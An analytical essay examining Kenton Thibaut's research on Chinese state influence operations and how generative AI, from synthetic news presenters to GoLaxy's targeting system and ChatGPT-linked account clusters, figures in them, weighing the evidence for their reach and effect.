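# Kenton Thibaut on Artificial Intelligence in Chinese Influence Operations

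## Thibaut's work and the idea of discourse power

Kenton Thibaut is a political scientist who studies how the Chinese party-state tries to shape what people abroad read and believe, and the role of digital technology in that effort. She is senior resident China fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group within the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Her Atlantic Council biography lists five years advising multinational firms on Chinese regulation, research on Chinese elite politics at the Brookings Institution, and a doctorate from Georgetown University on why countries adopt conflicting rules for cross-border data. She is proficient in Mandarin and lived in mainland China and Taiwan for more than five years. Data governance is still her main field, and her job description includes AI as one of the things that data controls help to shape.

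In the podcast interview *China's Overseas Influence Operations* (Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues, 2023), Thibaut recalled that her Chinese contacts, even the more liberal academics, had grown careful to keep to the official line. Partly for that reason, she turned to digital evidence, which did not depend on such contacts. DFRLab's researchers use publicly available material to find the origin of a story or a cluster of accounts, follow its spread across platforms and estimate its audience. *Chinese Discourse Power* (Thibaut, 2023) describes one such study, of Twitter hashtags promoting the claim that COVID-19 began at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland. The researchers mapped retweets and mentions from May 2020 to November 2021 and found that the account whose removal would most disrupt the spread belonged to the cultural counsellor at China's embassy in Pakistan,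 who posted under his own name. The method misses influence exerted in private, such as an ambassador's conversation with a newspaper owner.

AI is a side topic in most of what Thibaut has published. DFRLab groups her main reports into a three-year project. *Chinese Discourse Power* (Thibaut, 2022) traces the Chinese thinking behind the strategy. The 2023 report, which has the same main title, examines what the strategy has achieved and discusses AI chiefly as a tool that Chinese state media want for analysing audiences and producing news. The last report, *Effective US government strategies to address China’s information influence* (Thibaut, 2024), mentions generative AI in passing, in a section summarising the views of experts she consulted. She discusses AI more directly in an interview published in December 2023 and a case study of January 2026.

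### Influence operations and Spamouflage

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a foreign public or its leaders think or do. It is covert when the sponsor hides its involvement. American and European officials often refer instead to foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which covers deceptive or manipulative foreign activity in a country's public debate. Online, covert operators typically use sock puppet accounts, which misrepresent who runs them. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, can supply material for these accounts. Some of that material is synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, such as invented news presenters and deepfakes of real politicians.

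The Chinese operation that comes up most often in this literature is Spamouflage, a large China-linked network of fake accounts that mixes political posts with unrelated spam. Researchers also call it Spamouflage Dragon or Dragonbridge. It had forerunners. Thibaut dates some of the first reported social media operations attributable to Beijing to 2014, when journalists found fake Twitter accounts attacking the Tibetan independence movement. Activity then rose and fell with the news. In a set of accounts that Twitter later released, Chinese-language tweets went from 761 in August 2017 to 47,041 that November, as Western media reported on the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. (Her executive summary describes a jump of over 6,000 percent in new accounts, but the numbers in the body of the report that yield that percentage count tweets.)

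The research firm Graphika named Spamouflage in 2019, after finding it targeting the Hong Kong protests. In December 2021 another firm, Miburo, found more than 2,000 accounts spreading party-aligned disinformation on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By June 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, thousands of Dragonbridge accounts were disparaging Australian, Canadian and American rare-earth mining companies, apparently to protect China's hold on that market. Thibaut credits US agencies with disrupting the network, and much of her later argument depends on her judgement that it had "minimal reach".

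### The power to speak and the power to be heard

Thibaut argues that fake accounts can be understood only as part of a larger ambition, which Chinese officials call *huayuquan*, or discourse power. Thibaut defines it as an ability to set the agenda through narrative, with the aim of reshaping global governance, values and norms to legitimise a state's power and make it easier to exercise.

Thibaut reconstructs the idea from party documents and the work of Chinese scholars, who began by studying the United States. They argue that US dominance rests not only on arms and money but also on the treatment of American values as universal, and that institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund often tie their support to market and democratic reforms. They see China as a "rule taker". From the French philosopher Michel Foucault, the scholars borrowed the idea that whoever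 produces knowledge about right and wrong can train others to behave accordingly, and from Mao Zedong they took the language of struggle. Interest in the topic grew after 2008, when China recovered from the financial crisis faster than the West. Under Xi Jinping, it became part of a national story in which Mao ended China's suffering at the hands of foreign aggressors, Deng Xiaoping ended its poverty, and Xi is to end its suffering from foreign criticism.

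Discourse power has two components. The power to speak is the ability to articulate a coherent vision of world order to foreign audiences, and the power to be heard is the ability to make those audiences accept it. Acceptance depends on building a country's values into the norms, rules and technical standards that govern relations between states.

Human rights are a good example. In The China Project's *Xi’s push for discourse power*, an interview about the 2022 report, Thibaut explained that Beijing promotes a definition that puts each country's right to choose its own path of development ahead of personal and civic freedoms. Chinese diplomats use the power to speak when they present this definition at the United Nations. Thibaut reports in the 2024 brief that similar wording appears repeatedly in a draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact, which is a step towards being heard.

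Discourse power is similar to soft power, Joseph Nye's term for getting one's way by attraction instead of force or payment. But a government could hold discourse power over people who dislike it, if the rules they live under reflect its preferences. Thibaut called it "a kind of structural power" in the 2023 podcast, which fits that reading. Propaganda is one means of gaining it. Disinformation, the deliberate spreading of falsehoods, is another, but a government can do without it. In July 2022, nearly every major Kenyan newspaper ran a column by the Chinese ambassador denying that his country sets debt traps in Africa. Whatever the merits of its argument, the column was propaganda published under his own name, not that of an invented person.

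Other analysts use the concept too. *Image control*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a toolkit that ranges from positive messaging and elite outreach to deterrence and coercion, in a mix that varies by country.

### Media convergence

Thibaut uses another Chinese policy term, media convergence, to judge what China has built. It means combining domestic and foreign propaganda, the channels that carry it, and oversight of the underlying communication systems. She divides it into channel expansion, content innovation and governance.

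Chinese state media have expanded their reach abroad by buying, building and borrowing outlets. The most quoted figure for this spending is $1.5 billion a year since 2008. In her executive summary, Thibaut describes it as more than $1.5 billion spent on propaganda. In the body of the report, she writes that China "reportedly" invested around that sum in its international media presence, and that the estimate is probably low. The figure is best treated as an order of magnitude. Output is easier to count, and by January 2021 the news agency Xinhua was distributing about 7,300 articles, photos, videos and other items a day in fifteen languages.

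China tailors content for foreign audiences partly by disguising its source. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, pays foreign papers to carry a column called "China Observer" or "China Watch", which online editions often don't label as state-sponsored. More than forty outlets in twenty countries publish it. State agencies also give content away. In June 2022, over 80 percent of the China-related articles from Kenya's state broadcaster came directly from Chinese state media.

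Chinese officials had concluded from their own research that stilted official prose was putting foreign readers off, and they adopted a policy of "precise communication", which means tailoring messages to particular audiences. The government set up four State Key Laboratories for media convergence, housed at the Ministry of Education, the *People's Daily*, Xinhua and China Central Television. Xinhua's laboratory is tasked with using AI to produce and distribute news. An official mandate is weak evidence of what a laboratory can do, and Thibaut treats these mandates as statements of purpose.

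The last part, governance of infrastructure, concerns who writes the rules for networks and who supplies the equipment. During the drafting of the standards for 5G mobile networks, the Chinese firm Huawei submitted over 19,000 technical contributions and sent more than 3,000 engineers. Qualcomm, the most active American company, made about 6,000 contributions and sent almost 1,300 engineers. However, the number of contributions is a poor guide to success. Huawei submitted over 1,000 proposals for a related standard for connecting simple devices, and almost 200 were approved.

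AI also appears under this heading as a product that China exports. Chinese firms sell facial recognition and "safe city" surveillance systems to foreign governments and help write the international standards for them. Thibaut sees a loop between this trade and the tailoring of content. Foreign contracts give Chinese companies access to data about foreign populations, which the state can use to refine its surveillance, censorship and messages. Her evidence that Chinese companies collect this data is stronger than her evidence that it makes the messages more persuasive.

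### Why fake accounts are a small part

Thibaut's central argument starts from the claim, made in the 2024 brief, that Chinese leaders treat information as a domain the party must control and dominate for the regime to survive. The 2022 report provides some of the evidence for this, including Document No. 9, a leaked 2013 party communiqué that describes Western "universal values" as a threat to the party's legitimacy.

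Her next premise is that the party therefore coordinates its industrial policy for technology, its rules for governing technology and its dealings with foreign states, and links its conduct at home to its conduct abroad, while democratic governments keep these things separate. Her most detailed example is Zimbabwe, where the government signed an agreement in 2018 with a Chinese company, CloudWalk, for a national facial recognition database. According to analysts and activists, the Chinese principle that a state should control the internet within its borders inspired Zimbabwe's 2019 cybercrime bill. Meanwhile, the Chinese embassy ran a Twitter campaign accusing Zimbabwean journalists and civic groups of taking American money for negative stories about China. In August 2022, police made the first arrests of journalists under the new law.

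If influence works like this, counting fake accounts captures only one of its smaller tools. The 2024 brief, in its section on expert opinion, describes digital operations as "only a fraction" of the strategy. Thibaut herself says much the same, placing information operations under a "much bigger umbrella" of economic, political and social influence.

The premises show that fake accounts are part of a larger strategy, but even a small part could do a lot of harm, and the premises don't establish how much each one contributes. To judge that, Thibaut has to rely on evidence about effects. Networks such as Spamouflage have had poor reach, and she finds that China does best where a small elite makes the decisions and civic freedoms are already weak, though she calls this second finding anecdotal.

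Her own research also gives reason to qualify the claim of coordination. When the diplomat Zhao Lijian first promoted the Fort Detrick story in March 2020, the party's propaganda department reportedly had no advance notice, and the *People's Daily* posted a rebuttal. State media backed the story only by May, after it had become popular with the Chinese public. This looks more like officials catching up with one another than following a plan. The argument still holds, because it requires a shared purpose across the party-state, not perfect discipline.

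### How broad a definition?

American officials and researchers disagree about what counts as information manipulation. The narrow definition covers disinformation and propaganda that a foreign actor spreads through coordinated fake accounts, mostly on social media. The State Department's Global Engagement Center used a much broader definition in a September 2023 report. The Washington Times (2023) highlighted the report's findings on disinformation and bot networks, but the Center's definition also includes "exploiting international organizations and bilateral partnerships". Thibaut attributes the disagreement to the many forms Chinese influence takes, and suggests placing manipulation within a broader framework that she calls China's "weaponization of the information domain".

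The wide view can make ordinary diplomacy count as an offence. Every large state has an interest in its reputation, funds broadcasters, invites foreign journalists and lobbies in international bodies. Eleanor Albert, who hosted the 2023 podcast, raised a version of this objection with Thibaut and asked how Chinese practice differed from that of the United States.

Thibaut answered that Chinese entities put editorial pressure on local media in the countries where they have invested, and that embassy officials back up that pressure, whereas Western support for journalism tends to come without editorial conditions. She had made a similar distinction in her interview with The China Project, where she said that spreading positive stories about China is not inherently bad, but pressuring foreign officials to censor negative ones is. She also rejected the phrase "exporting authoritarianism" there,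 partly because it ignores the choices of the governments that buy Chinese technology.

Her texts therefore allow a reasonable reply, which is that discourse power is a goal a state may pursue by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is the pursuit of that goal through deceit or pressure, such as an unlabelled advertisement, a sock puppet, or a call to a minister about a cartoonist. On this reading, the concept of discourse power explains what Beijing wants, but only the use of deceit or pressure is grounds for objection.

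The reply works well for censorship but less well for technical standards. Chinese delegates to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, vote as a bloc, unlike other countries' engineers, but voting together is neither secret nor coercive. Thibaut notes that American standards proposals, like Chinese ones, can include recommended uses. The resulting rules could be bad for civil liberties, as she believes they are, even if nobody was manipulated. The word "weaponization" blurs the difference between harmful rules and manipulation, and a government that adopted it as a working definition would still need her narrower test to tell whether it had faced a hostile act or just lost a vote.

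## What AI adds to Chinese influence campaigns

According to Thibaut, generative AI can help a Chinese influence operation make profile photos for fake accounts, translate, tailor messages to an audience, and create fictional news presenters. She described these uses in a November 2023 interview with PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The article, *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections* (Tuquero, 2023), mostly paraphrases her. Its estimate of the labor saved comes from Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who said that content which once took a team of 40 people "might now just take a few".

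### Profile photos and translation

A fake account looks more convincing with a face. If an operator copies a real person's photo, someone may trace it with a reverse image search, but an AI-generated face has no original to find. Thibaut said that China used AI-generated faces on a small scale in 2019 and 2020, for both bots and sock puppet accounts. The photos were easy to recognise as fake because the software of the time often distorted ears or hands.

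The article gives no figures or account names to support this, but the dates are consistent with other evidence. Experts told Tuquero that the first publicly identified use of an AI-generated face in a social media campaign was also in 2019, on a network of Facebook accounts that posted about Donald Trump's impeachment, conservative ideology and religion.

Investigators in those years could also look for repetition. According to researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, earlier campaigns relied on people to write the posts, and the same messages kept reappearing, which helped platforms find and remove the networks. Better image generators draw the ears correctly, and text generators can reword a message as often as the operator likes. Investigators therefore depend more on how accounts behave, such as when they post and which other accounts they promote.

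Thibaut said AI makes translation more efficient, which helps people outside the United States run campaigns inside it. She gave no example, but later research explains why this matters to China in particular. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) examines the Chinese companies that monitor and steer online opinion for government clients. The authorities can draw on a part-time network of 20 million volunteer commenters at home, organised through the Communist Youth League, but for campaigns abroad they are short of skilled staff who know the language well enough. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease that shortage and let the same staff quickly put out material in many languages.

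### Precise communication before ChatGPT

Tailoring matters more than the other uses because it could make messages more persuasive as well as cheaper. Thibaut told PolitiFact that China had been pursuing more precise communication since tools such as ChatGPT appeared in 2022. She meant that it was replacing generic pro-China and anti-American narratives with ones based on an audience's local interests and needs.

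Thibaut's 2023 report shows that the policy predates ChatGPT by several years. In 2016, Xi called for more innovation in the media. By her count, Chinese academic publications on AI in news production and distribution rose from 58 that year to 447 in 2018. Xinhua opened its State Key Laboratory in December 2019. That month, the chairman of the academic committee at the *People's Daily* laboratory said the lab's role was to use big data to fit content to specific audiences. Xinhua's president wrote in 2021 that the agency would "expand from broad-spectrum propaganda to individual expression".

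The method starts with software that collects what people abroad write about China in news outlets and on social media. Semantic analysis then sorts the material by meaning and attitude, and clustering groups similar items. Analysts compare the public opinion they find with the opinion Chinese media had hoped to create, and editors adjust the next message to narrow the gap. Thibaut cites a 2021 Chinese assessment which found that people in Arab countries still mostly thought of China as an exporter of cheap, low-quality goods, even though Beijing had been promoting the slogan "community of common destiny" there. An editor with that finding might commission stories about Chinese engineering and leave the slogan for later.

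Some Chinese academics also want precise communication to include choosing a communicator who suits both the target and the content, according to *1 Key for 1 Lock*, a September 2022 Recorded Future study that Thibaut cites.

Thibaut's main example of the data work is Nebula, a Beijing company that signed a contract in 2016 to provide a data platform to the international arm of China Central Television. Nebula collects material in dozens of countries and several languages and feeds it into a single platform for China's external propaganda bureaus. Its clients include tourism agencies, the foundation that oversees the Confucius Institutes, and the People's Liberation Army. The company says it can "accurately judge the cognition, emotion and attitude feedback" of people, businesses and governments in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, so that state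 media can adjust their propaganda in time.

These are a vendor's claims, taken largely from Nebula's announcements and presentation slides. The contract and the client list are good evidence that Chinese institutions wanted the service. Thibaut says that the state *can* use such data to promote tourism or to help the army wage psychological warfare against Taiwan, but she gives no example of a message that changed because of Nebula's data. Nor does she give one for the government tenders she mentions, such as a $320,000 program to build a database of foreign journalists from Twitter and Facebook, and a $216,000 program for the Beijing police to study what is said on Western platforms about Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Thorne (2020), in *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms*, calls such collection only one of several prerequisites for data-driven propaganda.

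The report's best evidence of actual tailoring involves diplomats, with no mention of AI. In August 2021, Chinese embassy accounts in Africa promoted partnership with China in English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. That month, accounts aimed at the Middle East and North Africa mocked American policy in Afghanistan in Arabic, Turkish and Urdu. Thibaut sees growing sophistication in this. Real officials posted these messages, but tailoring by region is far less specific than "individual expression".

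Before 2022, Chinese agencies could automate collecting and sorting information much more easily than writing. Someone still had to turn a finding about Arab opinion into a story that Arab readers would finish. A 2019 Chinese study that Thibaut quotes argued that propaganda would work far better "if intelligent human-machine dialogue can be continuously realized" in different languages and cultures, but warned that existing AI would run into bottlenecks. ChatGPT and its successors made such dialogue possible. Thibaut's remark to PolitiFact makes most sense as a claim that generative AI supplied a missing part of an existing plan.

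### Wolf News

Wolf News, the only case Thibaut named in the interview, is a poor example of tailoring. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes two videos that Spamouflage accounts promoted on platforms including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in late 2022. Each lasted between one and a half and three minutes and used stock images, news footage and a robotic English voice. A man and a woman presented the news under a grey-and-white wolf logo, for an outlet that almost certainly didn't exist.

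Graphika first took the presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search then found the same two people in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the man introduces himself as Mr. Cruise and says he is an avatar. Both were stock characters, named "Jason" and "Anna", from Synthesia, a British company that sells AI-generated presenters for training and marketing videos. Customers type a script and get a finished video within minutes, and subscriptions started at $30 a month. Synthesia said it screened all content and did not approve political material, but these videos evidently got through.

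One video accused the US government of answering gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". The other stressed that the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Americans care about gun violence, which may be why the case came up. Tuquero places it directly after Thibaut's remarks on tailoring, so it reads as Thibaut's illustration of tailoring, though she may have offered it as an example of AI-made content in general. Apart from the choice of gun violence as a subject, the videos are one anti-American message and one pro-China message, the kind of messaging that precise communication was supposed to replace.

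The scripts were also full of grammatical errors, even though the avatars the operators had bought looked convincing. ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old at the time. None of the videos Graphika identified had more than 300 views, and the network used its own fake accounts to promote them. Graphika judged that the main benefit to the operators was fast, cheap production. The avatars replaced a studio and two actors, and using them required no knowledge of the audience.

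### GoLaxy's targets and its accounts

Better evidence on tailoring came in 2025 from leaked internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University recalls following a colleague's link to the 399 pages, which were in Mandarin. He showed them to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first "very skeptical". Neither the newspaper that first reported the leak nor the researchers who found it quote Thibaut, so comparing the documents with her 2023 remarks tests those remarks against outside evidence.

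The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. GoLaxy tells officials that the system serves the contest for international discourse power, the ambition Thibaut puts at the centre of Chinese strategy. GoPro draws on 8 million sources, from newspapers to messaging services. Each day it groups the material into sensitive political events by region, identifies the people and outlets involved and their views, and then selects targets. For two events, the new national security law in Hong Kong and a planned visit to Taiwan by the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, the company says it was monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. From these it picked out more than 3,000 main participants, over 100 opinion leaders and over 20 news organisations.

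Analysts next prepare a reply by looking for falsehoods and gaps in logic in the other side's statements, and for disagreements within that side. The pitch suggests answering Western critics by quoting Elon Musk's remarks on China's handling of the pandemic.

This is precise communication aimed at a named person rather than a region. The pitch treats the 2020 Hong Kong law as recent, so the company was selling the idea about two years before ChatGPT. Generative AI came later, and by 2025 GoLaxy's website advertised the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

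Goldstein and Benson think GoLaxy already combines profiles of its targets with adaptable AI personas that engage and manipulate them. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, they wrote that the days of generic bots and mass targeting "are over". They repeat their description of GoLaxy's methods in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026).

The evidence for a working system is weaker than that. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. When the company promoted Musk's praise of Chinese pandemic policy, it used fake Facebook accounts much as Russian troll farms had, and public opposition still forced Beijing to abandon the policy. In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters, which shows planning but not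 who, if anyone, received the messages. According to the files, GoLaxy also had profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, but American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any election work, but after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

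Ohlberg places GoLaxy in a crowded industry where most systems still depend on human operators. She reports that researchers who examined the fake accounts named in the files found them at an early stage of development, with no sophisticated campaigns yet. According to the documents, the company was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. To avoid detection, each GoLaxy persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and within a fixed time zone, which raises the cost of adding personas. A language model can write a thousand different comments for almost nothing, but posting them from a thousand believable accounts still requires devices, addresses and months of ordinary-looking activity. The uses Thibaut lists mostly concern content, which may now be easier to obtain than believable accounts.

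The GoLaxy files are stronger evidence than anything Thibaut cited in 2023 for her view that Chinese organisations want to tailor messages. They don't settle whether the organisations can tailor them well.

### Two clusters of ChatGPT accounts

According to the Taipei Times (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau has identified about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, which it says China produced with generative AI. The bureau is a party to the conflict, and its totals measure only volume. Still, Taiwan and the mainland share a written language, apart from the form of the characters, so the totals suggest that AI is useful even where translation matters little.

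OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a closer view, because the company could read the operators' instructions. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of both wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese. Those running the first cluster asked for posts mainly in English and Chinese, while those running the second also asked for Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use. This is the clearest confirmation of what Thibaut said about translation.

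The first cluster also tailored some of its content to Americans. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They took a regional American newspaper's report on a power grid operator's capacity auctions, which set what generators earn for being available at peak demand, and had ChatGPT turn it into comic strips and short comments arguing that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posted these on X under the names of invented Americans, alongside links to genuine news stories. The posts used a local grievance and did not praise China, which is close to the technique Thibaut described. The execution was uneven, and one hashtag, #datacentersuccess, seemed to contradict the posts' argument.

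The same operators chose their personas with some care, posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failings. They hoped that messages to one person would lead to content for a much larger audience.

The second cluster more closely resembled older campaigns. Its operators ordered large numbers of short comments that accused the United States of hegemonism and of betraying its allies. For cartoons about tariffs and technology, they specified that President Trump should appear and Xi Jinping should not. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Making content easier to produce has evidently not ended generic messages, and may even encourage them.

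The first cluster used ChatGPT partly for clerical work, such as writing code to log in to several platforms, formatting spreadsheets and polishing reports to superiors. One report explained how to build lifelike Facebook personas and keep backup accounts ready in case the platform removed the originals. None of these tasks is on Thibaut's 2023 list, but they directly affect how much work it takes to keep accounts running. ChatGPT refused some requests, including one for personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

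Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no engagement. The company has an interest in the subject because it depends on new data centres and because related accounts targeted it with false claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked. Its evidence covers only operators who chose an American product. OpenAI had reported in February that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, where no foreign company can read the prompts. The two clusters may therefore be a poor guide to the most careful Chinese operations.

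## Reach, influence and elections

Most of the campaigns described so far reached few people, but an influence operation doesn't always need a large audience. Reach is the number of real people who see a message, persuasion is a change in what they think, and political influence is a change in what voters or officials do. A video can reach millions of people without persuading any of them, and an ambassador can have political influence by winning over a single minister.

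Thibaut thinks Spamouflage reached few people. In 2023, she wrote that most studies find China's general messaging "not especially resonant" with local audiences, although some early research suggests it can convince people that the Chinese model delivers growth and stability better than democracy does. She thinks Chinese efforts are most effective at gaining political influence, especially where Beijing can win over a small elite or put pressure on Chinese communities abroad. She therefore distrusts assessments that rely only on opinion polls.

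### The audience for Spamouflage

The phrase "minimal reach" comes from a part of the 2024 brief in which Thibaut summarises experts' views, and she gives no figures for it. Her colleagues at DFRLab give some in *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024), published under the lab's name. It describes a network that closely resembled Spamouflage, in which ten accounts wrote the posts and 165 bots reposted them over the year to 18 July 2024. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump that month, the network spread a false rumour that he was dead.

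One post had more than 44,000 views, but most had far fewer. Posts by one of the ten accounts averaged 4,065 views, and those by another averaged 956. It would be hard for 165 bots to produce 4,000 views a post, so some real people probably came across the posts. But X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it.

Results from a larger data set were similar. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks, three it had connected to China and three to Iran. Analysts from DFRLab and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their findings in the Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (2022). DiResta, who worked at the Observatory, reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, about 84 percent, got no likes.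 These totals combine the Chinese and Iranian networks, so the percentage for the Chinese networks alone could be higher or lower.

There are exceptions. In DFRLab's November 2024 case study, *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game*, Thibaut describes Spamouflage accounts that posed as Trump supporters. One reposted a false Russian story that the Biden administration had sent a neo-Nazi to fight in Ukraine. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared the post, and it got hundreds of thousands of views. The operators couldn't count on someone like Jones sharing their posts, but a network that posts constantly only needs this to happen occasionally.

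### The Venezuela study

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A week later, Thibaut described the Chinese response in DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags*. On the Chinese platform Weibo, hashtags about the foreign ministry's statements ranked first for many hours. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a page on why the United States could arrest people so easily had over 43 million views.

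The state broadcaster CCTV posted an AI-made parody of a popular meme song on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. In the video, a dancing bald eagle in a suit boasts that conflicts in Iraq, Syria and Venezuela have brought greater control of oil, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How China and Russia are using Maduro’s capture to sway U.S. discourse*. The video received over 2.1 million likes in China. Fake accounts then promoted it on X, where it got "barely any organic traction", meaning few real users liked or shared it.

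Thibaut takes the English lyrics as a sign that CCTV wanted a foreign audience. It may have wanted a domestic one too, since it released the video on a Chinese app, where plenty of people evidently enjoyed seeing Trump mocked in his own style. She also writes that the episode "represents a new era of state-sponsored discourse", but one broadcaster's video and some posts on X are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Iranian state outlets posted AI-made videos about Venezuela that same week, so any new era would not be particular to China.

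The video's origin is certain because CCTV published it openly. Thibaut describes the X accounts only as "likely linked to Chinese sources", because they behaved like bots and resembled Spamouflage. They also shared AI-generated material claiming that Washington wanted Venezuela's oil. She doesn't say how many accounts there were or offer technical evidence such as login records, which usually only the platform holds. The resemblance is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether a state agency, a contractor or an imitator ran the accounts.

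Open state media and covert accounts often do different jobs. DFRLab's *China deployed anti-US narratives in chaos following Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports that official outlets tended to stick to the facts, framed from Beijing's perspective, while pro-China accounts on global platforms spread divisive stories. In the Venezuelan case, the state broadcaster made the mocking content and the fake accounts helped distribute it.

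In *Hostile state responses to US action in Venezuela* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and foreign manipulation, compared posts about Venezuela by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media and diplomatic accounts from 3 to 9 January. Chinese accounts posted the most but got the least engagement per post. They published more than 4,900 posts, against 2,600 from Russian accounts and 900 from Iranian ones. Russian posts on X, Facebook and Instagram averaged nearly 900 likes and shares, close to double the Iranian average and almost triple the Chinese one.

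Some Chinese posts did better. A Xinhua cartoon of Uncle Sam injecting oil into his arm had more than 85,000 views on X, nearly twice as many as the most-viewed post in DFRLab's 2024 covert network. Hiding the sponsor evidently doesn't guarantee a bigger audience. ISD's figures can't show who liked the posts or whether anyone changed their mind, and its searches may have missed some posts in non-European languages.

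### How much doubt is enough?

Thibaut thinks Beijing can erode confidence in American leadership without persuading everyone to accept its account of Venezuela. In her view it "only needs enough doubt among allies, partners" and existing sceptics. This is plausible up to a point, since an alliance can weaken if a few ministers start to hedge, even while most citizens still support it.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese messages cause the doubt. ISD notes that the three governments' arguments often mirrored those of America's own allies, and Chinese outlets quoted critics in South Korea, Japan and Slovakia. In those cases Chinese media were repeating doubts that allies already had. Thibaut's example of a division in the alliance is the dispute between Denmark and the United States over Greenland, which Chinese outlets amplified but didn't start. If trust in Washington fell that month,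 the obvious explanation is the US government's own actions.

The claim also has no threshold for how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counts, no evidence could refute it. A testable version would need a specific audience and outcome. For example, Chinese state television's Spanish service posted heavily about Venezuela, so researchers could show its coverage to some Spanish speakers and other news of the same events to similar people. If confidence in the United States fell equally in both groups, the Chinese framing would have had no additional effect. To test the effect on officials, researchers would need to find out whether ministers took up arguments that had reached them through Chinese channels and then voted or signed contracts differently. Thibaut writes that the "strategic information effects are already in motion", but her evidence is about output and engagement.

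### Elites and diaspora communities

Her case for political influence rests more on elite capture, which means gaining influence over a country's decision-makers rather than its general public. The experts she consulted for the 2024 brief told her that Beijing had recognised the limits of open messaging in the United States and had turned to proxies, some of them unwitting, and to state and local officials who know less about its methods. Her November 2024 study gives an example from New York, where a group belonging to the United Front, the party's network for cultivating allies outside its ranks, held a session to endorse a city council candidate. View counts on X would not measure this kind of influence. The example also does not show that the endorsement won any votes or that the candidate did anything in return.

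Pressure on Chinese communities abroad works differently. According to the same experts, public criticism of an emigrant signals online operators to harass that person. Darren Linvill, who tracks Spamouflage at Clemson University, told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) that the network is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" but more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts so often attack members of the diaspora. A threat can work even if only its target reads it, but the effect is hard to measure because people who stop speaking leave researchers little to count.

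Influence operations can target even very small electorates. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt* describes coordinated pro-China accounts that targeted the Tibetan diaspora's February 2026 vote for its parliament in exile.

### WeChat and Canada's elections

Thibaut's most detailed work on a diaspora and an election is DFRLab's *China-linked WeChat accounts spread disinformation in advance of 2021 Canadian election* (2021). WeChat is a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users, and many first-generation immigrants get their news from it. Media outlets need approval from Chinese censors for what they publish on it for overseas readers.

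Before the vote on 20 September 2021, a WeChat account called "Toronto consulate" in Chinese sent its followers a daily news list. The account belonged to HuayiNet, a translation company that works closely with Chinese consulates. Its "consulate certified" label referred to the company's status as a supplier, not to the news. On 10 September the third item, after a report on a digital identity card, was an essay about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament. It warned that his proposed register of foreign influence would lead to the monitoring and suppression of Chinese Canadians, and urged readers to spread the word. Chiu strongly denied the claim. Thibaut argues that the ordinary news around the essay made it look like fact. The operation involved no AI, as she describes it.

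Chiu lost his seat by nine points, a swing of more than 15 points since the previous election, and partly blamed the attacks. Thibaut doesn't claim that they cost him the seat. The pandemic and anti-Asian racism were on voters' minds, and a group of Chinese Canadian Conservatives said their own party's stance on China had alienated people. Outsiders also can't see into private WeChat groups, so nobody could count the people who saw the essay. She adds that Beijing may have concluded that the attacks worked, even if the result was a coincidence.

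She is less consistent about who was behind it. She opens by citing "signs of a coordinated campaign" but later finds "at least the potential of coordinated behavior". She points to HuayiNet's official ties, phrases that the essay's original publisher shared with party newspapers in its Hong Kong coverage, and an attack on the Conservatives in the *Global Times*, a party tabloid, on the day the essay first appeared. The Maple's *Debunking Claims Of Supposed Chinese Election Interference* complains that the press accepted the "most maximal conclusions" of this and similar reports.

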